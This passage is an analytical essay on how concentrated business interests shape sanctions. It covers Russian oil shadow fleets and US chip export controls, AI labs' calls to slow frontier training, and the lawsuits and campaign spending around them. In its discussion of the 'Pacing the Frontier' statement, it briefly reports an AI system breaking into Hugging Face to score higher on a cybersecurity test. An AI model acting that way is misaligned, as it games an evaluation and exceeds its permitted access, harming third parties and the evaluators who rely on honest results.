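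The growth was not steady either. Tankers with links to G7 countries carried 36.2% of Russian crude in July, their highest share in a year, with Greek operators driving the increase, according to Aris (2026), in *G7-linked tankers' share of Russian oil exports hits one-year high*. Prices make it hard to believe that all of this shipping was compliant, as the industry describes it. Dividing October's seaborne oil revenue by KSE's volume gives about EUR 81 a barrel, far above the $44.10 cap. If all of the 37% carried on G7-linked tankers had sold within that cap, the rest would have had to average more than EUR 100. This estimate is rough because refined products have their own caps and the revenue and volume figures come from two organisations. Still, some Western shipowners and insurers were probably relying on false attestations.

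### The fading force of American tanker sanctions

When the EU lists a tanker, it bars the ship from EU ports and services. A shadow tanker that uses neither can keep operating, and most do. Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues (2026) found in *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* that ships on the EU's list carried 89% of shadow-fleet volumes in June 2026.

An American listing also exposes foreigners who deal with the ship to secondary sanctions. A Chinese port or an Indian refinery that ignores this threat may lose access to the dollar. Brooks, in *Shadow Fleet Impunity in the Baltic*, gives this as the reason US sanctions have hurt far more than European ones. Brooks and Harris (2025), in *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia*, found that US sanctions still had a substantial advantage in August 2025, after the EU and Britain had greatly expanded their own lists.

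By the following summer the advantage had shrunk. Volumes on US-listed tankers fell by more than 80% at first but had risen again by July 2026, according to Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions*. American waivers that let listed ships deliver their cargoes between March and June probably contributed. The last waiver expired in mid-June, so the July figure may mean that ports and buyers no longer expected Washington to punish them, even with the prohibition back in force. In the evasion condition, that would be a fall in the chance of a penalty without a change in the rule. But high prices could also have raised volumes by making an unchanged risk worth taking, and one summer is too short to tell the two explanations apart.

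The lists also differ a lot in length. Brookings counted 671 ships under EU sanctions, 627 under British sanctions and 216 under American sanctions, and 524 of the tankers were not on the American list. American sanctions are the strongest but cover the fewest ships, and a Russian exporter can use tankers the United States hasn't sanctioned with much less worry about how Asian ports will treat them.

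### Why did Washington ease the sanctions?

In October 2025 the US Treasury blacklisted Rosneft and Lukoil, two of Russia's largest oil companies. Five months later, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran, the Treasury began to make exceptions. The first licence covered only deliveries to India. Within days the Treasury issued a second licence without that geographic limit, as Quinn Emanuel's *OFAC expands temporary authorization for delivery of Russian oil* (2026) explains. The second licence applied to oil already on ships by 12 March and ran until 11 April.

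OFAC renewed the waiver on 17 April, despite earlier signals that it wouldn't (gCaptain, 2026), and again in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the May extension would help oil reach "the most energy-vulnerable countries" (Al-Monitor, *US extends Russian oil sanctions waiver*, 2026). The waiver lapsed on 17 June, after President Trump had said the United States could soon increase sanctions "because the oil is now flowing" (S&P Global, *US lets Russian oil sanctions waiver expire amid Iran deal*, 2026).

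These licences covered only oil that Russia had already loaded. But the April renewal moved the loading deadline from 12 March to 17 April, which retrospectively legalised cargoes loaded between those dates. An exporter could reasonably have concluded that it was worth loading oil and waiting for the next licence. The May renewal kept the April deadline, according to gCaptain's *U.S. extends Russian oil waiver through June as oil markets tighten* (2026), so exporters had less reason to take that risk again. Brookings judged in August that American waivers had offset much of the effect of sanctioning Rosneft and Lukoil.

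A second round of easing followed in October. The Treasury authorised certain sales and imports of Russian diesel until 7 April 2027, as Webindia123's *US Treasurys OFAC issues licence permitting Russian-origin diesel fuel imports* (2026) reports, and it extended the Lukoil exemption into 2027. In September Trump had signed a law penalising purchases of Russian oil and gas, but on 16 October he waived the penalties, days before they were due to take effect. *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (Singh and Ward, 2026) reports that the law provided for tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the five largest importers of Russian crude or gas. These tariffs would have raised the cost of buying for the governments that shelter their refiners. Members of Congress from both parties criticised the waiver, according to Raufoglu's *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions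 On Russia Before They Take Effect*.

Trump gave the national interest as the reason. Analysts told Singh and Ward that the new measures could have raised oil prices further just before the midterm elections, when Americans were already paying more because of the war. But Singh and Ward also describe Trump as warming towards Russia and publicly criticising Ukraine's president. If fuel prices drove the easing, the sanctions should return when oil gets cheaper, as they briefly did in June. But cheaper oil won't bring them back if Washington eased them to improve relations with Moscow.

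In either case no trader had to pay for a lobbying campaign. Motorists are a latent group in Olson's sense, but they vote, so a government facing an election has reason to protect them even if they don't lobby. The prediction that diffuse gains lead mainly to evasion is therefore too simple for oil, because it covers only those who profit from breaking the sanction and omits the much larger group that pays more for fuel when it is enforced. Drezner's finding that governments damage sanctions more than smugglers do fits the events of 2026 better.

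One of the relaxations had had little effect by the end of October. Trump and Putin had agreed that Russia would supply over 300,000 tonnes of diesel to American and world markets. But Wickenden found that no Russian diesel had been unloaded at a US port that month, and that some tankers that had seemed to be heading there changed course. Like the H200 chips that Chinese customs turned away, the diesel was legal to sell before it was shipped in large quantities.

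### Greek shipping and the European veto

The oil case also has concentrated interests, and Greek shipping is the clearest example. According to RANE's *EU bloc agrees to watered down 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026), EU ambassadors approved the package in July 2026 only after giving Greece a renewable one-year exemption that lets EU companies keep shipping Russian liquefied natural gas (LNG) to countries outside the bloc. CREA calculated that the exemption would let one Greek company, Dynagas, redirect up to 7.4 million tonnes of LNG after the EU's own import ban begins in January 2027. That is about four times what EU ships carried in this trade in 2025, when the cargoes were worth around EUR 1 billion.

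This exemption covers LNG, so it is not strictly part of the oil sanctions, but it is a useful test because it came out of the same negotiation and involved the same target, war and officials. Dynagas, a single identifiable firm that stood to gain a great deal, received an exemption, while the hundreds of tankers, managers and registries that each gained a little got around the rule instead. The theory predicts this, though one exemption is a small sample. Dynagas is close to what Olson called a group of one, whether it lobbied for the exemption or Athens acted unprompted.

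The EU's voting rule helps explain how a medium-sized country managed this. When several governments must approve a change, lobbying to relax sanctions becomes less worthwhile and lobbying against new ones becomes more so. All 27 members have to approve an EU listing or package, so a company that wants to block one needs to persuade only one government. Concentrated interests can therefore weaken European sanctions without a repeal, by narrowing or delaying the next measure.

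A complete ban on maritime services for Russian oil, which the EU has made legally possible but not scheduled, would take all of this business from Greek tankers. Aris reports that Athens has been lobbying Brussels to soften the sanctions, and Greek owners have an obvious interest in keeping the ban unscheduled. Harris, who is not a shipowner, also argues against a ban in *The one problem with Russia's shadow fleet Europe still hasn't addressed*. If Western-owned ships left the trade entirely, there would be no ships left through which to enforce the price cap.

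### Iran

Iran's oil trade is narrower than Russia's. China takes most of Iran's oil, according to *How Iran, China, and Russia Use the Shadow Fleet* (Joja, 2026). The main buyers there are independent refiners, many in Shandong province, which buy at a discount. These firms do little business in dollars, so they have less to fear from American secondary sanctions than a large state oil company. The United States has acted against a Shandong refinery over Iranian oil, as Brookings notes, but other independents can take the cargoes. Joja judged in February 2026 that Iranian exports remained "largely untouched" by enforcement.

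UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal. This may not improve enforcement of the oil sanctions, even though Drezner's results might suggest that an international organisation's backing helps. The restored resolutions don't prohibit buying Iranian oil in general. China and Russia, both permanent members of the Security Council, also refused to accept that the sanctions were back, so the UN couldn't reassure anyone that China, Iran's main customer, would comply.

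The United States has both loosened and tightened its sanctions on Iranian oil. In the early weeks of the war, the Treasury licensed the sale of Iranian crude until 19 April (Paul Weiss, *OFAC issues coordinated energy-related general licenses for Venezuela, Russia and Iran*, 2026). On 8 October it sanctioned what it called the remnants of Iran's shadow fleet, and on the same day OFAC issued an amended licence for Russia. The same office was tightening sanctions on one oil exporter while making exceptions for another, which counts against a general loss of interest in enforcement.

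India also treats Russian and Iranian oil differently. It buys very large amounts of Russian crude, but Kharon reports that early in 2026 it seized three tankers that the United States had sanctioned for carrying Iranian oil. A government that protects its traders from one sanction may help enforce another that costs them less.

### What the sanctions still cost Russia

In January 2026 The Economist found that American and European measures were sharply raising the cost of running shadow tankers and could turn the fleet into a liability for Russia, according to UNITED24 Media's *Are Sanctions Finally Sinking Russia's Shadow Fleet?* (2026). The war has since raised prices and Washington has issued its waivers, so Russia can probably bear that cost more easily now. But Russia still sells much of its crude at a discount, as American Action Forum's *Oil in the Shadows* describes, and a discount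 reduces its income even when the sale evades every rule. Poorly enforced sanctions can therefore still take money from their target, though part of that money goes to whoever helps with the evasion.

The cap could also be more effective. Wickenden estimates that a cap of $30 a barrel, with lower caps on products and full enforcement, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25%, or EUR 3.4 billion, in October. That is a large cut given that most of the trade has escaped the cap, and it depends on Western ships continuing to carry Russian oil.

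European governments have meanwhile put more effort into enforcement. Between January and August 2026 they seized nine shadow tankers around the EU, according to Hill Dickinson's *Sanctions update* (2026), and the EU's foreign policy chief proposed to lengthen the sanctions list by a third. The listings of 16 November targeted the companies behind the ships. Schuler (2026), in *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*, reports that they covered the managers of three firms that own already-sanctioned vessels, several of which used to belong to the Russian shipping giant Sovcomflot or its associates. They also covered a group of Dubai companies around Lidoil, which according to the EU manages tankers through shell companies, and a Moscow insurer that had covered a blacklisted tanker. Replacing a manager who knows the trade, or an insurer that ports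 will accept, should take longer than changing a ship's flag, which can be done in weeks, but it is too early to measure the effect.

The fleet remains hard to dismantle. Labh (2026) argues in *Will the oil-tanker shadow fleet ever be brought back into line?* that sanctions are turning these ships into a parallel trading system, whose operators are unlikely to want to return to Western rules even if relations improve. The United States is now trying to bring some of the ships back. In October it began authorising sales of sanctioned tankers so that they could carry legal crude, according to gCaptain's *U.S. to Allow Dark-Fleet Tankers to Shed Sanctions, Wright Says* (2026). The energy secretary, Chris Wright, denied that this amounted to lifting sanctions, as The National's *US allowing 'dark fleet' oil tankers to ship crude, Energy Secretary says* (2026) reports. His denial is reasonable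 if each sale permanently shrinks the fleet, but sellers may be able to use the money to buy other old tankers. The fleet would then stay the same size, and its owners would have gained a legal way to sell worn-out ships.

Age may shrink the fleet more than any blacklist, since 93% of the shadow tankers KSE counted in October were over 15 years old. Brooks argues that the fleet would shrink on its own if Western owners could no longer sell ships to Russian front companies. An EU ban on such sales would need the vote of Greece, whose shipowners have been among the main sellers.

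## Which firms lose from restraint in AI, and do they want the same thing?

The EU exemption for Dynagas covered a trade worth around EUR 1 billion a year. Nvidia makes more than that in profit every two days, so it easily meets the lobbying condition. Other AI companies are large enough to meet it too, but they are in different businesses, so a control that costs one company money may protect another. Nvidia sells chips, Anthropic and OpenAI use them to develop AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft buy them to rent out.

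### What export controls cost the chip sellers

Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and 93% of it came from data-centre products, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Most estimates in 2025 put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 80%, though they differed over whether to count the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. In the autumn quarter of 2025, Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $51 billion, while that of AMD, its closest American competitor, took in $4.3 billion, including sales of ordinary server processors.

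China used to supply much more of this revenue. According to Nvidia's annual reports, customers in China and Hong Kong provided 26% of its revenue in the year to January 2022, before the first big controls, and 13% in the year to January 2025. Sales to these customers still rose over that period, from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, because Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit each version of the rules and Chinese companies bought them. After Washington restricted those chips too, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

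If China still supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue and Nvidia's sales elsewhere were unchanged, Chinese customers would be adding about $17 billion a quarter. At a gross margin of about 75%, those sales would earn Nvidia roughly $13 billion before overheads. Spending $10 million on lobbying would pay for itself even if it raised the chance of regaining a single quarter's sales to China by only a tenth of a percentage point.

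The loss today is probably smaller than that. Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary, so it is still rushing to secure parts. As long as it can sell every chip it can get made, each chip it sells to China is one it can't sell elsewhere. Nvidia has also raised its outlook for revenue growth next year to about 75% (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026), so it hardly needs China to satisfy investors in the short run. Huang's argument against the controls was mostly about the longer run. He argued that Chinese developers cut off from Nvidia would write their software for Huawei's chips instead, and that Huawei could later compete with Nvidia everywhere.

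The other sellers have less at stake in total but may depend more on China. AMD said the controls would cost it about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025. China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, up from about 14% in 2022. It also provided about two-fifths of the sales of Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, in the year to March 2025. Both percentages rose after the controls began because Chinese factories bought many of the older machines that remained legal, partly to stock up before the rules tightened again. Equipment makers therefore have more to lose from the next restriction than they have lost from the existing ones. They lobby in The Hague, Tokyo and Washington, so no single government can give them everything they want.

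### Who gains when a rival can't buy chips?

Anthropic has supported strict chip export controls for years, although it buys a great deal of computing power itself. In April 2025 it backed the AI Diffusion Rule and asked the Commerce Department to tighten parts of it. It said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters, which Nvidia publicly dismissed as tall tales. That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but this evidently didn't change Anthropic's position. Two months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

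Amodei's stated reason is security. In a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also has a commercial interest in the same outcome, since Anthropic sells no chips and competes with the Chinese laboratories that want them. It's hard to tell the two motives apart from outside, and the difference may not matter much for predicting what Anthropic will lobby for.

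The large cloud firms divided over the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal that would have made chip designers offer scarce AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, saying its sales abroad did not deprive American customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the measure and Amazon supported it in private, while Google and Meta had taken no position. Microsoft and Amazon are among Nvidia's biggest customers, and priority would have helped them in a shortage. Google needs Nvidia less because it has its own chips, which may be why it took no position. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill.

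Large, rich companies stand on both sides of the fight over relaxing chip export controls, so it is not pure client politics in Wilson's sense. But their incentives to spend money on it are unequal. Nvidia would take most of the gain from a relaxation, whereas if Anthropic prevented one, OpenAI, Google, Meta and every other American developer would share the benefit of a weaker Chinese rival, whether or not they had helped. Strict controls are therefore a collective good for these developers, and Olson would expect them to spend too little on defending them.

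The table extends the comparison to training limits and gives the direction one would expect from each company's main business.

| | Chip export controls | A training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers (Nvidia, AMD) | Lose Chinese customers | Lose some demand from every frontier developer |
| Equipment makers (ASML, Tokyo Electron) | Lose Chinese factories as customers | Lose later, if fewer chips are needed |
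| AI laboratories (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Gain if Chinese rivals fall behind | Lose growth, but save money if rivals are bound too |
| Cloud firms (Microsoft, Amazon) | Gain easier access to scarce chips | Lose rental income from training |

Google appears in three of these rows at once, since it develops frontier models, rents out computing power and designs chips.

A training limit would bind very few companies directly. The four biggest laboratories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Meta also develops large models. Spending on AI chips is also concentrated, though less than it was. "Hyperscale" customers, the giant cloud and internet companies, paid Nvidia $60.1 billion in the October quarter, or 56% of its data-centre revenue. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses paid the remaining $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a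 year earlier. The growth rates imply that the hyperscale share was about 69% a year earlier. More companies now own enough chips to care about a training limit, even if few of them train frontier models. Some of the new owners rent their chips to the laboratories.

### Could the stock market protect these firms?

The S&P 500 weights each company by market value, so the biggest companies move it most. At the end of 2025, Nvidia made up nearly 8% of the index, and the seven largest American technology companies made up about a third. If Nvidia's shares fell by 25%, the index would fall by about 2%, and someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks it would lose about $2,000. If all seven companies' shares fell by 25%, the loss would be more than $8,000.

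A loss that falls first on a few companies could reach millions of voters, much as the cost of oil sanctions reaches motorists. Savers whose pensions shrink may blame the government. Public pension funds that lose money may need larger contributions from taxpayers. Households that feel poorer spend less, which slows the economy. Officials who expect all this may drop a restriction before anyone asks them to.

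The effect should be much stronger for training limits than for chip export controls. Investors have watched Nvidia double its revenue with almost no contribution from China, so a stricter export rule would remove little of the growth they expect. A training limit would cut expected growth at several of the largest companies in the index at once.

Some evidence suggests that AI policy moves share prices. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell heavily after the November 2026 midterm elections because investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres. Goldman Sachs had warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. But the index can protect AI companies only if share prices influence policy, and the evidence for that is thin.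 The best example comes from trade policy. In April 2025 President Trump paused most of his new tariffs after shares and bonds had fallen sharply, and said that people were getting nervous. No comparable episode has connected a fall in AI shares with a decision on chips or training. Voters, presumably including many shareholders, also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, which suggests that electricity bills or nearby construction can matter more to them than an index fund.

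### What did the industry's campaign money buy?

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI industry's campaigning in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

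*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million spent by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage uses a different tracker, which recorded $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. So the part of the industry that opposes regulation was outspent, largely with another AI company's money. This count covers only spending on federal candidates. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that Leading the Future's network had said by April that it had raised over $140 million. The network also entered governors' races, including Florida's, where it pledged $5 million. Meta's own super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

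Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered. Gage counts three such races, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one, the South Carolina Senate race. There the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The network did better in safe seats, but such victories mean little. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, used the same method and claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were in doubt.

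The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated one critic without gaining an ally.

The election is weak evidence that voters punished AI money, because it was a landslide in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First backed candidates of both parties with the same message, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if the money made little difference. All eleven candidates targeted by groups hostile to the AI industry lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

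The results may still weaken the industry's influence because, as Stigler recognised, campaign money works partly as a threat. White similarly argues that the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's groups now, and AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said before the vote that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

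But these defeats tell us little about Nvidia's influence over chip export controls. The two networks fought over whether the government should regulate AI developers, and the largest donors Gage names for them are venture capitalists, Brockman and Anthropic. Olson expected business to do badly on such broad questions, but the licensing terms for one model of chip are a narrow question that voters don't decide. The industry also can't have run short of money, since the whole $79 million equals less than three hours of Nvidia's profit. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will be back in 2028.

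### The laboratories' calls to slow down

In 2026, several leaders of AI laboratories asked for a limit on training, or for something close to one, which suggests that large firms do not always resist limits on their main business.

In June Anthropic published a report arguing that a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI would probably be good, but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Pigman, 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*). Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and it could verify this. Lawfare described this as a market leader saying publicly that it was prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors did too.

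More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in late July. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An AI system had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

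In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Within nine hours, the heads of the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

These executives may not have meant it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed a slowdown. A leading company can benefit from rules that hold everyone in place. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while a start-up would struggle. Peltzman made the same argument about established drug companies. According to Fortune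 (2026), Amodei replied to similar criticism in August that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies.

The companies' sacrifices are a better guide to what they want than their statements. Anthropic committed unilaterally to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with badges, laptops and employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This means less secrecy and convenience, but it doesn't limit how fast either company trains models. OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while its safety work continued, which is a larger sacrifice if it would otherwise have done so.

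OpenAI also shows how hard it can be to say what a company wants. Its chief scientist signed the July statement and its chief executive endorsed slowing down in September, while its president was one of the largest donors to the network that campaigned for light regulation. Meta's chief scientist also signed the statement, while Meta was funding its own super PACs to shape state AI policy. A company's researchers, executives and investors may want different things, and politicians who want a reason not to act can cite whichever view suits them.

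### A legal obstacle to joint restraint

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which makes paid subscriptions worth less. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint relies heavily on the public replies to Amodei on 12 September and also cites the July statement, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

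According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to what they call the shortcut of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself. A laboratory can legally slow down alone, but this may only hand customers to a rival. Slowing down together could work, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less or to improve their products more slowly.

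The suit may well fail. A court could find that four executives who praise the same essay on social media haven't agreed to anything. But a company's lawyers usually advise against a risky agreement before any judge rules on it. A Lawfare article had warned in March that uncertainty about antitrust law was already discouraging the laboratories from working together on safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting.

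Antitrust law exists partly to stop small groups of companies, which can organise easily, from acting together against their customers. But under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, competitors may jointly lobby the government for a law even if it would reduce competition. Chip companies can therefore campaign together to relax an export control with little legal risk. Laboratories can also campaign together for a training limit, but they can't safely agree to observe one until the government imposes it.

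### Would firms accept a limit that bound them all?

Suppose that two laboratories each spend $40 billion a year on training and earn $50 billion in revenue, for a profit of $10 billion. If both halve that spending, their models improve more slowly and each laboratory's revenue falls to $45 billion, but its profit rises to $25 billion. If only one halves its spending, customers leave and its revenue falls to $15 billion, so it loses $5 billion, while its rival makes a $40 billion profit on revenue of $80 billion. These figures are invented and ignore other costs.

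| One laboratory's profit | If the rival halves its training | If the rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It halves its training | $25 billion | -$5 billion |
| It doesn't | $40 billion | $10 billion |

Each laboratory does better by continuing to spend, whatever the other does, so both end up with $10 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a training limit enforced on both would leave each with $25 billion. In this example the laboratories should welcome a binding limit even if they care nothing about safety. Each should also be tempted to break it, since a laboratory that cheats while its rival complies makes $40 billion. A limit that nobody can verify would be worth little to them, which fits Anthropic's insistence in June on verification.

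Chip sellers and cloud firms lose the $40 billion that the two laboratories save. Nvidia doesn't face this dilemma, because it sells to everyone in the race and earns more the harder they compete. It would have good reason to oppose the limit however many laboratories supported it. The suppliers' loss might be smaller if the laboratories used the spare chips to serve customers instead. Customers would also lose because progress would be slower, which is roughly what the four subscribers allege.

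In a real race some companies are ahead, so assuming two equal laboratories is also a simplification. A limit on how fast everyone may improve helps the leader keep its position, while a laboratory that has fallen behind may see a burst of heavy spending as its only way to catch up. The same company could support a limit one year and oppose it the next if its ranking changed. Small developers might accept a limit that applied only above a threshold they didn't expect to reach, then lobby to raise the threshold once they approached it. Raising it would be the kind of formal relaxation the theory predicts where gains are concentrated.

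Whether a company accepts a limit also depends on what the limit covers. In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports, among other things, a speed limit that would keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Lifland considers this inadequate and wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A laboratory would lose much less from a speed limit than from a pause, and could lose almost nothing if the limit is set above the pace it expected anyway. A company may also support a limit because it expects to do well under it, as DuPont did when it came to back limits on CFCs. Broad support in September 2026 is therefore good evidence that the laboratories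 would accept some limit, but weak evidence that they would accept one strict enough to hurt them.

Public share sales would probably make a strict limit harder to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing for what could be record offerings, and Anthropic's expected pitch to investors includes a potential market of $30 trillion, as Karpf notes. Investors who buy at a price based on that figure will want the growth it implies. Once the shares enter the main indexes, ordinary households' savings would depend on that growth too.

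Trump has also pushed back against coordinated pacing, and his administration doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. For the laboratories, a limit that binds "all of them" may have to include Chinese developers. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Lifland replies that making AI safe would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

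The fewer chips export controls leave Chinese developers, the longer American laboratories can slow down without being overtaken, and the less a domestic training limit hurts them. A laboratory that wants to slow down therefore has an extra reason to defend strict controls. Nvidia, by contrast, could make a training limit less likely by persuading Washington to let it sell more chips to China, even if it never lobbied against the limit itself.

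## How have large firms changed the US chip controls?

Nvidia has argued for years that it should be free to sell more chips to China. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration loosened the chip export controls three times, and Congress dropped a bill that would have tightened them. The theory predicts roughly this outcome when one firm gets most of the gain. But the US was also bargaining with China over tariffs and rare earths, and several officials believed that selling chips to China served American interests. In November 2026, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive turned much of Washington against the company within weeks.

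| Date | What happened | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for the most powerful AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the requirement to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to avoid it | Tighter |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter, on paper |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
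| July–August 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill | Tightening blocked |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Washington allows H200 sales for a 25% payment | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts renting chips to Chinese companies | Tighter |
| December 2026 | Three more bills are close to joining the defence act | Tighter, if enacted |

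### Chips designed to fit the rule

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600. About a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400, so it needed no licence. Nvidia then slowed the connections on its newer H100 to make the H800, which scored about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but could still be sold to China without a licence because its connections were slow enough.

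Slow connections matter most when thousands of chips train one large model together, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Good engineers can work around part of the problem. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, the basis of its success in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a lower tier for chips scoring 2,400 or more if their performance was high enough relative to their area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's score. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and the rule set no limit on memory speed. Memory speed matters for running a finished model because the chip has to read through the model's parameters for each piece of text it produces. The H20 was therefore quite good for running models,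 though poor for training them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a chip was redesigned around a threshold, she would restrict it "the very next day", but the H20 remained legal for the rest of the Biden administration.

Selling the A800 got around a rule that was still in force, so it counts as evasion even though it was lawful. This counts against the prediction that a large gainer will lobby instead of evading. That prediction assumed a large firm would be easy to catch and punish, but Nvidia had nothing to hide and faced no penalty. It risked only the cost of the redesign and a tighter rule later. Few small traders under oil sanctions have an equivalent option, although a refiner that turns Russian crude into diesel comes close.

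Lobbying achieved little in these years. In July 2023 the heads of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm met cabinet officials in Washington. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, also asked the government to hold off on further restrictions. BIS tightened the rule three months later. Nvidia was not yet spending much on lobbying, and reported about $640,000 for 2024.

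### The H20 ban and the rare earths

In April 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. NPR reported on 9 April that after the dinner the White House had shelved a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. The same day, the government told Nvidia that the chip would need an export licence. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and orders. Huang's access to the president evidently wasn't enough to prevent the restriction while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other almost daily.

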